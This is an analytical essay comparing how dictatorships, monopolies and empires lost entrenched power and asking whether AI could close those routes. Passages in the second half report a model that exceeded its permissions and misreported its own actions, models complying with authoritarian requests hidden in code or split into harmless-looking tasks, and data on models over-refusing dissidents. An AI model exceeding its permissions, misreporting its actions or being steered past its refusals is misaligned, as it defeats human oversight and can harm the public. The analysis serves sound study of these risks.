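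*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers 181 leaders of non-monarchic autocracies who were in power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Of those who had ruled for at least twenty years when they lost power, 31% died in office, revolts removed 24%, and coups only 10%.

Democracy was also half as likely to follow autocrats who had ruled for at least twenty years as those who had ruled for less. In the year after the longer-serving leaders left, the same regime was still in power in 45% of cases, a new autocracy in 31% and a democracy in 24%. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that long-serving dictators weaken institutions, sideline competent officials and undermine civil society, which leaves little for a democracy to build on.

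A dictator's death usually leaves the regime in place. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of cases (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016). Senior officials have a strong reason to agree quickly on a successor who will protect their positions. The risk seems to be greater when one man held most of the power, since *Why Dictatorships Fall*, a chapter of *How Dictatorships Work*, finds that the death of such a dictator is especially likely to cause a crisis. A year is also a short time to judge a succession. Stalin's regime was intact a year after his death in 1953, but within three years his successor had denounced him.

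Even an established autocrat may need ordinary soldiers. Bashar al-Assad inherited Syria's presidency in 2000 and held it for 24 years, including more than a decade of civil war. In late 2024, insurgents reached Damascus in less than two weeks because much of his army would no longer fight.

### Whether regimes get safer with age

A ruler can reach lock-in escape velocity only if the risk of losing power keeps falling, so it matters whether old regimes are safer than young ones. Leaders clearly become less likely to be removed by insiders the longer they rule, but the evidence on whether states become safer with age is mixed.

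*The vulnerability of aging states*, by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, found that premodern states' risk of ending rose over their first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed a few to survive for millennia. According to Washington State University, Chinese dynasties of the past two thousand years lasted at most about 300 years. An earlier study of 42 empires, which Resilience describes, found that age did not affect this risk. *Cliophysics* found a third pattern in some African countries, where the risk was high for new political systems, then lower and steady, then higher again, though other countries in the study followed different patterns.

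Even where the average risk of losing power declines with age, individual regimes may not have become safer, because the fragile ones tend to fall first. Suppose 50 regimes each have a constant 20% chance of falling in any year and another 50 each have a constant 2% chance. In the first year, the average risk is 11%. After ten years, about 5 of the fragile regimes and 41 of the sturdy ones are left, so the average risk is about 4%.

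Geddes and colleagues put the yearly risk of collapse at about 13% for military regimes and 2% for monarchies. Kailitz and Stockemer (2015) argue in *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types* that ruling monarchies and communist regimes last longer because the nobles or party officials who run them would lose their positions if the regime fell. An army officer has less to lose because he can usually return to his military career.

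A regime's age also depends on how researchers decide when one regime ends and another begins. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) presents data on more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016. Geddes and colleagues treat the Iranian monarchy of 1925 to 1979 as one regime. Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the CIA-backed coup of 1953, after which the Shah governed very differently. Where the two datasets overlap, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 487, including democracies.

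Djuve and colleagues also found that regimes tend to fall in waves. About 20% of them broke down in 1848, compared with between 1% and 5% a year from 1880 to the First World War. One regime's fall can encourage opponents of neighbouring regimes, and a great war can destroy several regimes at once. A long quiet period may therefore be weak evidence that rulers are secure. Revolts have also come in waves. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* reports that the share of departing autocrats removed by revolts rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War, but Djuve and colleagues found earlier peaks around 1848 and in the 1920s.

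### East Germany

East Germany's Communists had ruled for forty years when they lost control in 1989. Their secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million, roughly one for every 60 people. The system reinforced itself, because informers supplied secrets that helped the Stasi recruit or blackmail others, and people who thought any colleague might be an informer were slow to organise.

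The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, failed despite being well informed about the opposition. In June 1989 it counted about 160 opposition groups with around 2,500 active members. But the regime also relied on a closed border and on the Soviet army, whose tanks had crushed an uprising in 1953, and in 1989 it lost both. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, would not send troops to save the regime. In September Hungary let East Germans cross into Austria, and tens of thousands left.

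Weekly protests in Leipzig grew from a few thousand people in late September to about 70,000 on 9 October. Police, soldiers and factory militias were waiting for them. Local commanders got no clear order from Berlin and pulled their men back without firing. On 9 November a member of the party leadership mistakenly told reporters that new travel rules took effect immediately. Crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall, and border officers who had no instructions opened the gates. Voters removed the Communists in a free election the following March.

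*How Dictatorships Work* describes such collapses as a tipping process. People who hate a regime keep quiet while they expect it to survive, and speak up once enough others do. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, one is willing to protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, a third once two are, and so on. All 100 end up protesting. But if the second person is slightly more nervous and waits for two others, the first remains the only protester.

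The two towns are almost identical, so even a very well-informed secret police could fail to foresee which one would revolt. It would then have to stop the protest early, which would require people willing to use force. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found a similar pattern among long-serving dictators, who tended to die in office when the elite agreed on using repression and to lose power when senior figures defected.

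### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Communist Party's main advantage was its control of appointments. Generals, factory directors, judges and newspaper editors owed their jobs to the party and used those jobs to keep it in power. Insiders could replace a leader without endangering this arrangement, as they did when they forced out Georgy Malenkov in 1955 and Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

The Soviet Union's collapse began with a change of leader. After three elderly leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, the party leadership chose Gorbachev, who was 54. Economic growth had slowed, and the price of oil, a major Soviet export, fell sharply in 1986. Gorbachev allowed public criticism and, in 1989, partly competitive elections. These changes gave his opponents an audience and gave politicians in the Soviet republics authority that did not come from the party.

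In August 1991, hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December, more than 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence. The Soviet Union dissolved before the end of the month, 74 years after the revolution and less than seven years after Gorbachev took office.

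Scholars weigh the causes differently. A review of *How Dictatorships Work* in Majalla's *Paths to Power* names economic decay, the elite's mistaken expectations about reform and the loss of international support. Caplan puts most weight on new leaders' unwillingness to accept the hardship their system caused. The sequence of events suggests that Gorbachev's choices mattered a great deal. The economy was in trouble, but a leader who tolerated stagnation and was ready to shoot protesters might have kept the party in power for many more years. In June 1989, Chinese soldiers obeyed their Communist leaders' orders to fire on protesters in Beijing.

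### Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns, who became Japan's military rulers in 1603, had an unusually effective way to keep potential rivals weak. From 1635 they made the regional lords spend every other year in the capital, Edo, and leave their wives and heirs there permanently. The lords had to pay for two households and for long processions between them, which left less money for soldiers. This made them less able to resist the rule that was impoverishing them. The shoguns also confined almost all foreign trade to a few closely controlled ports.

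In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun's government had no navy that could resist him, and signed a treaty the next year. In 1858 it signed further treaties, which were unpopular.

After Perry's fleet arrived, the shogun's government wanted the lords to spend money on coastal defence. In 1862 it therefore cut the time they had to spend in Edo to 100 days every three years and let their families, whom it had held as hostages, go home. Two domains in the south-west, Satsuma and Choshu, bought Western weapons and formed an alliance in 1866. They defeated the shogun's army in January 1868, less than fifteen years after Perry's arrival.

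The shoguns had kept the peace for two and a half centuries without abolishing their rivals. In 1853 the domains of Satsuma and Choshu still had their own land, taxes and soldiers. If the shoguns had taken these away in the seventeenth century, the foreign threat might have led to reform under the shoguns, or to foreign conquest, instead of the shoguns' defeat by other Japanese.

### The American nuclear monopoly

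The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and for four years no other country had one. That monopoly is the closest historical parallel to a state with a decisive lead in AI. In principle, the United States could have used its advantage to reinforce itself by threatening to bomb any country that tried to build its own weapons.

In practice, the United States relied on secrecy and diplomacy to keep other countries from getting the bomb. A 1946 law stopped Americans from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb. That year the United States also proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949, with help from spies including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American design. Only weeks earlier, the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most probable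 date for a Soviet bomb. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

The American stockpile grew from about 9 atomic bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and ended the American monopoly. The larger stockpile did not slow Soviet research. To keep the monopoly, the United States would have had to use or threaten force against a recent ally with an enormous army in the middle of Europe. In the first years it had few bombs to do this with, and the American public wanted the troops to come home.

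This is good evidence that a leader may decline to use a short lead to make its position permanent, but it is only one decision by one government. Stalin might have chosen differently if the Soviet Union had been first, and a leader with a less destructive way to disable its rivals might have been more willing to do so.

### Two companies that governments brought under control

The East India Company was a private firm with an army. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It used the taxes to pay Indian soldiers, who conquered more land for it to tax. By the early nineteenth century it had roughly 200,000 troops and governed much of India.

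The Company also had influence in London, where many members of Parliament owned its shares. In 1783 it helped defeat a bill that would have placed its Indian government under commissioners chosen by Parliament. But Parliament still had some control, because the Company sometimes ran short of money and depended on a charter that, from 1793, Parliament renewed for only twenty years at a time. When the Company asked for a large government loan in the 1770s, Parliament attached conditions in the Regulating Act of 1773. Later laws gave ministers oversight of the Company's policies, ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813, and stopped it from trading at all in 1833.

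In 1857 many of the East India Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the revolt spread across northern India. British forces suppressed it, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown. The transfer came 93 years after the Company received its grant in Bengal and 85 years after the first law to regulate it.

People in Britain had reversed the East India Company's power, but for Indians the change mostly replaced one foreign ruler with another, which stayed for another 89 years. Whether the Company's rule counts as reversible therefore depends on whose options matter.

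Standard Oil, which John D. Rockefeller founded in 1870, grew through a similar loop in business. Railways gave it secret discounts because of its size, and its lower costs let it buy or ruin competitors, which made it larger still. By about 1880 it refined around 90% of American oil.

The United States took two decades to break up Standard Oil after Congress banned monopolisation in 1890. When Ohio's highest court ruled against the company in 1892, its owners reorganised it under New Jersey's more permissive laws. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the company into 34 parts.

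By the time the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, competition had already weakened the company. New companies had formed around huge oil discoveries in Texas and elsewhere, reducing Standard Oil's share of refining to about two-thirds. Rockefeller lost control of the industry but kept his shares in the successor companies, and he became even richer as their value rose. The court could break up his company because he had no power to choose the judges or ignore their orders.

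### Power that has lasted

North Korea's regime has been in power since 1948, longer than the Soviet Union existed. It has survived two successions from father to son, in 1994 and 2011, and a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people. It combines features of the two most durable kinds of autocracy, a ruling dynasty and a communist party.

Most of the usual ways of removing a ruler have been hard to use in North Korea. The regime allows no independent organisations that could lead a revolt, and it punishes whole families for one member's disloyalty. China supplies food and fuel, partly because it does not want the state on its border to collapse. Nuclear weapons, which North Korea first tested in 2006, make an invasion extremely dangerous.

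*How Dictatorships Work* suggests why economic disaster may not be enough to bring down a dictatorship. A ruling party can use its networks to shift the hardship of a crisis onto the people least able to overthrow it. When Venezuela's government ran short of money, it closed many of its subsidised food shops but not those in politically volatile Caracas. North Korea's rulers similarly gave priority to the army and the capital during the famine.

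Still, a regime can survive for a long time partly by luck. If 280 regimes each had a 5% chance of falling every year, about five would last 78 years by chance. North Korea's methods of control make it unlikely that luck alone explains its survival, but its age does not by itself show that its risk of falling is unusually low.

An institution's name and line of succession can last much longer than its hold on power. The papacy has existed for most of two thousand years, and one family has supplied Japan's emperors for at least fourteen centuries. Both institutions lasted partly because they could do without political power. The emperors reigned throughout the Tokugawa period while the shoguns governed, and the papacy continued after losing its large territories in central Italy by 1870.

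Venice is a better example of lasting political control. In 1297 its leading families largely closed the Great Council, which chose the city's officials, to outsiders. Venice's head of state, the doge, held office for life, but other nobles chose him by a complicated mixture of votes and lotteries and watched him closely, so no single death threatened the system. These families governed for 500 years, until Napoleon's army arrived in 1797.

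### Comparing the cases

The last column of the table gives the time from the first serious challenge to the end. The starting points, which involve some judgement, are Hungary's decision to open its border, Gorbachev's appointment, Perry's arrival, the Soviet decision to build a bomb as quickly as possible, the Regulating Act, the 1890 antitrust law and Napoleon's invasion of Italy.

| Case | How the advantage reinforced itself | Exit route | Years of dominance | Years from challenge to end |
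|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | Informers deterred opposition and helped to recruit more informers | Mass revolt, after its foreign protector withdrew support and police held back | 40 | Less than 1 |
| Soviet Union | Officials owed their jobs to the party and used them to protect it | Succession by a reformer, economic failure, defection by insiders | 74 | 7 |
| Tokugawa Japan | Costly duties kept the lords too weak to refuse them | Domestic rivals overtook it after foreign pressure | 265 | 15 |
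| US nuclear monopoly | The bomb could have stopped others from building one, but the US did not use it that way | A rival caught up | 4 | 4 |
| East India Company | Taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more land to tax | Takeover by law, after a revolt by its own soldiers | 93 | 85 |
| Standard Oil | Size brought discounts, which paid for further growth | Competition, then break-up by law | About 30 | 21 |
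| Venice's ruling families | Council members controlled who could join the council | Defeat abroad | 500 | 1 |
| North Korea | Control of food, jobs and punishment keeps people from organising | None so far | 78 | – |

How long someone has held power seems to be a poor guide to how quickly they can lose it. Venice's ruling families held power for five centuries and lost it in about a year. The two companies declined more slowly than most of the governments, probably because laws can remove privileges one at a time, whereas a dictatorship may collapse as soon as enough people expect it to.

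Most of these endings involved more than one exit route. The revolt in East Germany depended on a change of policy in Moscow, which followed the deaths of three Soviet leaders. The order to break up Standard Oil came after new oilfields had created competitors. A challenger who opened one route could therefore make others easier to use, and a ruler who closed one could have the opposite effect.

In nearly every case, the challengers benefited from at least one of three things that the leader could not fully control. Some people could refuse to cooperate, such as the commanders in Leipzig and Moscow and the Company's soldiers in Bengal. Some rivals remained independent, including Satsuma and Choshu, the Soviet Union, the Texas oil companies and Napoleon's France. And human rulers died, so Gorbachev came to power much sooner than he would have if Brezhnev had not aged.

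Seven of the eight cases ended, so this selection may make power look more fragile than it is. The cases are also too few and too varied to show how often entrenched power is lost. A historian who chose North Korea, the Saudi monarchy and Communist China could make power look durable. The large datasets avoid much of this problem because they include regimes that survived, but every regime in them relied on people to do its policing and fighting.

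Every ruler so far has had at least one of three weaknesses: subordinates who could refuse orders, independent rivals, or a death that would force a succession. The Tokugawa shoguns left armed rivals in place. Venice's nobles solved the problem of succession but had foreign enemies. Even North Korea has generals who could disobey, neighbours it cannot control and a leader who will die. Averages from past regimes therefore cannot show how long a ruler with none of these weaknesses would last.

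## Whether AI closes the routes by which power has been lost

AI might one day free a ruler from disobedient subordinates, independent rivals and the problem of succession. No AI system has done so yet, although surveillance has made some revolts harder to organise.

### Defection by insiders

To stop insiders from bringing down a ruler, AI would have to do the work of everyone who could topple the ruler by refusing to cooperate. That includes riot police, prison guards and soldiers, as well as the tax officials and engineers the government needs to function.

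AI has gone furthest in surveillance. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, points out that programs can read people's messages and track their movements without wages. When the political scientist Molly Roberts began studying Chinese censorship, it was mostly people who read posts and decided which were objectionable. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, she says that governments once struggled to recruit, train and monitor enough people for such work, and that those people's interests might have differed from the government's.

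Force still depends on people. After the protests of 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to identify women who broke its dress code. The cameras did not prevent an uprising in January 2026, when millions protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras could not have replaced gunmen who refused to shoot. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) write in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that China's government also still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations.

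A ruler who did replace these people would need AI that reliably followed orders, which even the leading companies struggle to build. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its permissions and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). A police robot with the same faults might raid the wrong house and then report that it had followed its orders.

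This is evidence that loyalty is hard to achieve, but not that AI would side with the public. A model that exceeds its authority might be more brutal than its orders require. OpenAI also caught the problem before release, and a careful ruler could test AI in the same way, though one racing against rivals might not wait for the results.

Disloyalty in an AI army would also probably be all or nothing, unlike a mutiny. If each of 10,000 soldiers has a 10% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, and they decide independently, about 1,000 will refuse and the ruler will still have about 9,000. Ten thousand robots running the same model would probably all react the same way, so a 10% chance of refusal would mean a 10% chance of having no army. The ruler could test the order in simulations first, which would be hard to do with soldiers, but that would help only if the model couldn't tell a simulated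 order from a real one.

Some developers want AI to refuse such orders. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. Under this constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If every powerful model behaved this way, a ruler who automated the army would face as many potential defectors as before.

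Current models do not reliably refuse to help with authoritarian tasks. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Andy Hall asked several leading models for such help. Some refused direct requests, but all complied when he hid the request in code. A government could also divide a mass arrest into tasks that look harmless, with one system matching faces, another planning bus routes and a third assigning space in buildings, so that none had enough information to recognise the arrest.

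Better training might fix this, but research that makes AI more reliable helps whoever controls it. A method that got a model to follow Anthropic's constitution without fail would probably work just as well for a dictator's decrees. A government that obtained the model's weights could retrain it not to refuse. So refusal by AI protects the public only while someone other than the would-be ruler controls the training, or can at least check what the model has learned.

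Automation would also give power to the engineers who maintain the robots. A ruler who pays 100,000 soldiers $20,000 a year each spends $2 billion. For a tenth of that, he could pay 200 engineers $1 million each, and he could watch them much more closely. But a single engineer might be able to put a hidden instruction into every robot. If each engineer had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against the ruler in a given year, there would be an 18% chance that at least one did so that year. The ruler could require several people to approve each change, or he could hand the maintenance to AI as well, but then his control would again depend on whether that AI was loyal.

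### Mass revolt

AI could protect a ruler from revolt by finding organisers before a crowd forms, or by dispersing the crowd without relying on police who might change sides. Governments already use it to find organisers.

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) is the broadest study of this. It uses yearly expert ratings of how far each government monitored, censored or shut down social media, filtered or shut down the internet, and promoted social media under its own control. It combines the ratings into one score and compares that score with later protests and regime collapses in dictatorships between 2001 and 2017. The main analysis of protests compares each regime with itself at other times and adjusts for factors such as population and how long the leader had ruled.

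When a regime's score rose by one unit, slightly more than the typical variation between cases, its chance of facing any protest in the next year fell by about 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58%, so most regimes would still have faced protests. A separate measure of the number of protests fell by roughly 6% to 10%.

The evidence on whether digital repression keeps regimes in power is much weaker. In an average year, 3.7% of the dictatorships studied collapsed, and the risk was about 1.3 percentage points lower for those that scored one unit higher on digital repression. At those rates, the average regime would last about 42 years instead of 27. But the result was not statistically significant under other standard methods, and when a regime increased its digital repression, its own risk did not measurably fall. The study included only 41 collapses, so it could easily have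 missed a real effect.

Frantz and colleagues also found that torture and political killings increased after digital repression did. They suggest that surveillance helps governments choose their victims. In Egypt, for example, the authorities installed software on dissidents' phones to read their email and see whom they met, and at least 33 opposition figures were arrested. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book *Repression in the Digital Age*, governments that monitor the internet can select their targets, while those that shut it down tend to use violence more indiscriminately.

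Most of this evidence about AI is indirect. Shutting down the internet does not require AI, and the data end before modern language models existed. The study of facial recognition in Chinese cities by Beraja and colleagues is more direct, and it suggests a larger effect on unrest.

Even so, public protests in China have increased along with surveillance, according to the China Dissent Monitor counts that Carrozza and colleagues cite. They accept that there might have been even more protests without the surveillance. Many of these protests are about unpaid wages, seized land or local corruption, and a government can survive thousands of them if it keeps them from joining together.

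Clumsy surveillance can help people unite against a government. During the pandemic, people in China needed a green health code on their phones to travel freely. When a banking scandal broke out in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such abuses added to the anger behind the nationwide protests that November.

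Jennifer Pan, a Stanford political scientist whom Truex interviewed alongside Roberts, thinks the public reacted because the lockdowns disrupted daily life for much of the population. She is not sure there would be much of a backlash if surveillance harmed only a few people while reducing street crime for everyone else. More accurate AI might therefore make a regime safer, partly by giving fewer people a reason to revolt.

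Opponents can use AI too. Roberts suggests that it could do some of the work of the civil society groups that China has suppressed, such as searching millions of government documents for evidence of corruption. Pan points out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its political restrictions. Such a model can run on a private computer, which would make it harder for the government to monitor than a chatbot on a company's website.

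Commercial models often refuse requests that would help dissidents. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that ten of them refused an average of 34% of requests for material criticising governments in countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for freer countries. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) argues that models trained for safety also routinely refuse to help people get around rules imposed by an illegitimate authority. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu) found that Chinese models refused political questions substantially more often than non-Chinese models did.

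Dissidents can write leaflets without AI, however. Their harder task is convincing people that enough others will join them, and on this AI may favour the government. If 5,000 accounts promise to come to a demonstration, the organisers can no longer be confident that even 1,000 belong to real people. The police could create fake accounts for almost nothing, either to identify those who reply or to make the turnout look disappointing.

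Digital repression has failed before. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that protest movements organised online succeeded in Armenia, Sudan and The Gambia. Crowds usually win when soldiers and police do not fire on them, as in Leipzig in 1989. AI surveillance alone therefore makes revolt less likely but not impossible. If machines also did the shooting, even a very large crowd would have nobody to persuade to hold fire.

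### Succession

AI systems do not age, so a regime run by AI would not need an heir. Medicine that stopped ageing could give a human ruler part of the same benefit. Caplan sees succession as the main source of change in communist states, but Sandberg's analysis, which Forethought cites, found that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule.

Most dictators lose power before ageing ends their rule, but ageing would matter much more if AI closed the other routes. Suppose the average dictator rules for 12 years and would rule for 16 without ageing. The yearly risk of losing power is then about 6.3% from other causes and 2.1% from ageing, if both are constant. If loyal AI cut the risk from other causes by nine-tenths, the average reign would be about 37 years with ageing and 160 years without it.

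| | Average reign with ageing | Average reign without ageing | Gain from ending ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other risks as now | 12 years | 16 years | 4 years |
| AI removes nine-tenths of other risks | 37 years | 160 years | 123 years |

The 12-year starting point is invented, and the real risk of dying rises with age, but the general result does not depend on the exact numbers. Sandberg's estimate applies to a world where generals and crowds usually remove rulers before they die, so it is weak evidence of how much death would limit a ruler whom nobody could remove.

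Caplan is instead concerned with whether a regime keeps its policies after its leader dies. Loyal AI could make it easier for a new leader to change them. If all the Soviet security forces had been machines that obeyed whoever held Gorbachev's office, the hardliners who detained him in 1991 could not have done so. A reformer who inherited such a state could free prisoners, dissolve the secret police and call elections without persuading anybody, though a cruel heir could make things worse just as easily.

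A ruler who feared this could order the AI to obey a stored version of himself instead of his heirs. He would have to trust it to still interpret his wishes correctly decades after his death. Current AI systems can imitate how a person writes, but nobody has tested whether an AI would keep the same aims while governing a country for thirty years.

*AGI and Lock-in* points out that if AI sped up the social and technical changes that cause wars and shifts of power, people might live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year. Even a ruler with no interest in the distant future would then have reason to make the regime very stable, because he might not otherwise survive the next decade.

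### Whether AI leaves rulers badly informed

Rulers who punish criticism hear less of it, and may not realise how angry people are until a revolt begins. The historian Yuval Harari has argued that AI will solve this problem for dictators by letting them collect and use information about everyone in one place.

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues instead that AI can reinforce a regime's own fantasies. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) explains that this happens because officials falsify figures that affect their careers, and AI that learns from those figures will repeat the errors. Dictatorships also have few critics who could point the errors out. A minister might distrust a governor's report of a good harvest but believe a computer model that relied on the same report.

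The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a related idea, which he calls the "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment censor themselves, so their posts contain little that could teach AI to recognize real dissent. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company uses to detect politically sensitive material. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* finds that AI censors less accurately as repression increases, especially in a political crisis.

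Adding more censored posts barely helped. Suppose 10,000 people in a population of a million are angry about a bank failure, but only 100 dare to write about it. Censorship software will learn the phrases those 100 use. Collecting ten times as many posts adds more examples of what bold people write, but none of what the other 9,900 would write if they were not afraid. When a crisis comes and they all speak at once, the software may not recognise their words.

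Posts in Chinese from Twitter did make the model significantly more accurate, because people there could write more freely. Yang and Roberts conclude in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies can improve the AI that dictatorships use for repression. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that this benefit is limited, because people on Weibo and WeChat use coded language that may not resemble what people write on foreign sites. A government that ruled the whole world would have no free country to collect such data from.

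Newer AI probably escapes part of this problem. Language models learn from text from many countries and can often work out an unfamiliar code word from its context, so they should be better than older software at recognising dissent that people express. Yang has argued that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem. That argument seems most convincing for opinions that people never express. A regime could look for clues to these opinions in bank statements, medical records and people's movements, but it would still need honest answers from some people to check its guesses.

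Censoring the models could cause further errors. Roberts found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused to analyse some Chinese legal documents and misread others, though a security ministry could use a version without the restrictions. Foreign models would not give it an entirely independent view because, according to Fortune (2026), Western models are also trained on some text that the Chinese state controls.

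Dictators can learn about discontent without allowing free speech. Some run secret opinion polls. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that China often leaves complaints about local corruption online, which lets the central government see which officials are performing badly. The Communist Party has also held power since 1949 despite sometimes being disastrously misinformed.

Bad information therefore seems more likely to cause serious mistakes than to remove a ruler directly. Those mistakes matter most when a rival, a general or a crowd is ready to exploit them. If AI had already eliminated all such threats, a misinformed ruler could go on being wrong for a very long time.

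### Foreign rivals, economic failure and overtaking

Loyal AI at home would not stop a foreign army, and a foreign government could have loyal AI too. To protect a ruler from defeat abroad, AI would have to give one country a decisive military advantage over all others, or make every country too dangerous to attack. Nuclear weapons already largely deter attacks on the countries that have them. There is no sign yet that AI has given any country a decisive advantage, since the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

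Economic failure would be less dangerous to a regime if AI cost less than the people it replaced. Suppose a regime has an income of 100 and pays its soldiers and officials 40. It is in serious trouble once its income falls below 40. If AI did the same work for 10, the regime could lose nine-tenths of its income and still keep order. But it would then have nothing left for weapons and research, while a neighbour that still had an income of 100 and also spent 10 on keeping order would have 90. Poverty would therefore still leave the regime vulnerable to its rivals, even if it no longer caused a mutiny at home.

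Other countries could still overtake a ruler who forbids his own citizens to compete with him, because he cannot order foreigners to stop inventing things. To close this route, he would need a runaway lead that lasted long enough for him to stop other countries from developing AI.

Rival rulers might also close these routes by agreement. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that states with different aims could jointly design an AI system and give it enough military power to enforce a compromise between them. This could prevent wars, but two dictators could also use it to guarantee each other's rule, even if neither country were strong enough to dominate the world. Each would need assurance that the other had not tampered with the system, and current methods of checking what a model will do are too unreliable to provide it.

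Smaller dictatorships may become more dependent on foreign help. Carrozza and colleagues note that governments that could never have built a surveillance system like China's can now buy important parts of one. Pan observes that if those governments run Chinese models, Beijing could later keep the technology for domestic use, and that American companies could cut off access to theirs. Such a regime would resemble East Germany, which was safe only as long as the Soviet Union wanted it to be. A foreign supplier could not take back an open-weight model that the regime had already downloaded, but could withhold updates and chips.

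The equipment can also outlast the ruler who bought it. Carrozza and colleagues argue that once a government has connected a camera network to its national identity database, the network will be hard to remove, whoever is in power. A revolution could therefore replace the ruler but leave the network for the next one to use.

### Break-up by law

Courts and legislatures can break up an AI company only if someone will enforce their decisions. The company could try to make itself too important for the government to risk a dispute with it, as the fictional Apex AI did. A head of state with loyal AI police could ignore the court. Neither has happened in the United States, where the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

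Speed could become a problem even if everyone obeyed the law. A main concern of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is that technology could accelerate while people and institutions mostly did not. The United States took 21 years to break up Standard Oil after passing its antitrust law. If AI brought a century of progress in a decade, those 21 years would contain about two centuries of change at today's rate, and by the final judgment a company might have little in common with the one originally sued. Judges could use AI to work faster, but witnesses, appeals and elections would still take time. A legislature could avoid some of the delay by setting limits in advance that took effect automatically, such as a cap on one company's share of the country's computing power.

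### Data centres and chips as weak points

The Alliance for Securing Democracy, which studies authoritarian threats to democracies, argues that dependence on digital systems will become an "Achilles' Heel" for authoritarian governments. Human police can still patrol during a power cut, but AI police may depend on data centres that need constant electricity, cooling and network connections, and that an enemy can find in satellite images.

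Outsiders could also try to weaken a regime more slowly, by refusing to sell it advanced chips, which few countries can make. If a tenth of its working chips failed every year and it could not replace them, half would be gone in less than seven years. But the regime could reserve the remaining chips for its police. If enforcement needed only 5% of the original computing power, it could continue for about 28 years, while hospitals and businesses went without. North Korea's rulers made a similar choice when they fed the army and the capital first during the famine.

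A prepared regime could also spread its data centres across the country, bury some of them, and give each robot enough computing power to work alone. These measures would cost money and might make the system less efficient, but they use existing technology. Software is harder to protect in this way, because a flaw in one copy of a model is likely to be in all of them.

A foreign military could exploit this weakness by bombing a power station, and a disloyal engineer could do so by sabotaging an update. Ordinary citizens would find either much harder, and a blackout would probably hurt them before it hurt the regime. Under a single world government, no foreign military would remain, and the ruler would own the chip factories.

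Chips and data centres are therefore more useful for preventing one actor from becoming dominant than for removing it afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across several democratic countries. If one country makes the chips, another makes the machines that produce them, and a third houses many of the data centres, a leader who tried to take over would need the cooperation of all three governments.

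### A verdict on each route

Today's AI has weakened some of these routes but has not fully closed any of them. The table gives the most likely outcome if AI became loyal and capable enough to replace people in enforcement, first for a ruler who still had foreign rivals and then for one who controlled the world.

| Exit route | Now | Loyal AI, with rivals abroad | Loyal AI, with no rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
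| Defection by insiders | Open, because force still needs people | Mostly closed, apart from a few engineers and flaws that every copy shares | Mostly closed, for the same reasons |
| Mass revolt | Harder, but open | Nearly closed unless outsiders help | Nearly closed |
| Failed succession | Open | Open if the AI obeys a human heir, closed if it obeys a lasting copy of the ruler | The same |
| Economic failure | Open | Partly open, because the regime must keep up with its rivals | Nearly closed |
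| Defeat abroad | Open, though nuclear weapons limit it | Open, with the same limit | Closed |
| Overtaking by a rival | Open, with gaps of only months | Open unless the lead runs away | Closed |
| Break-up by law | Open where governments obey courts | Closed if the ruler controls the enforcers | Closed |

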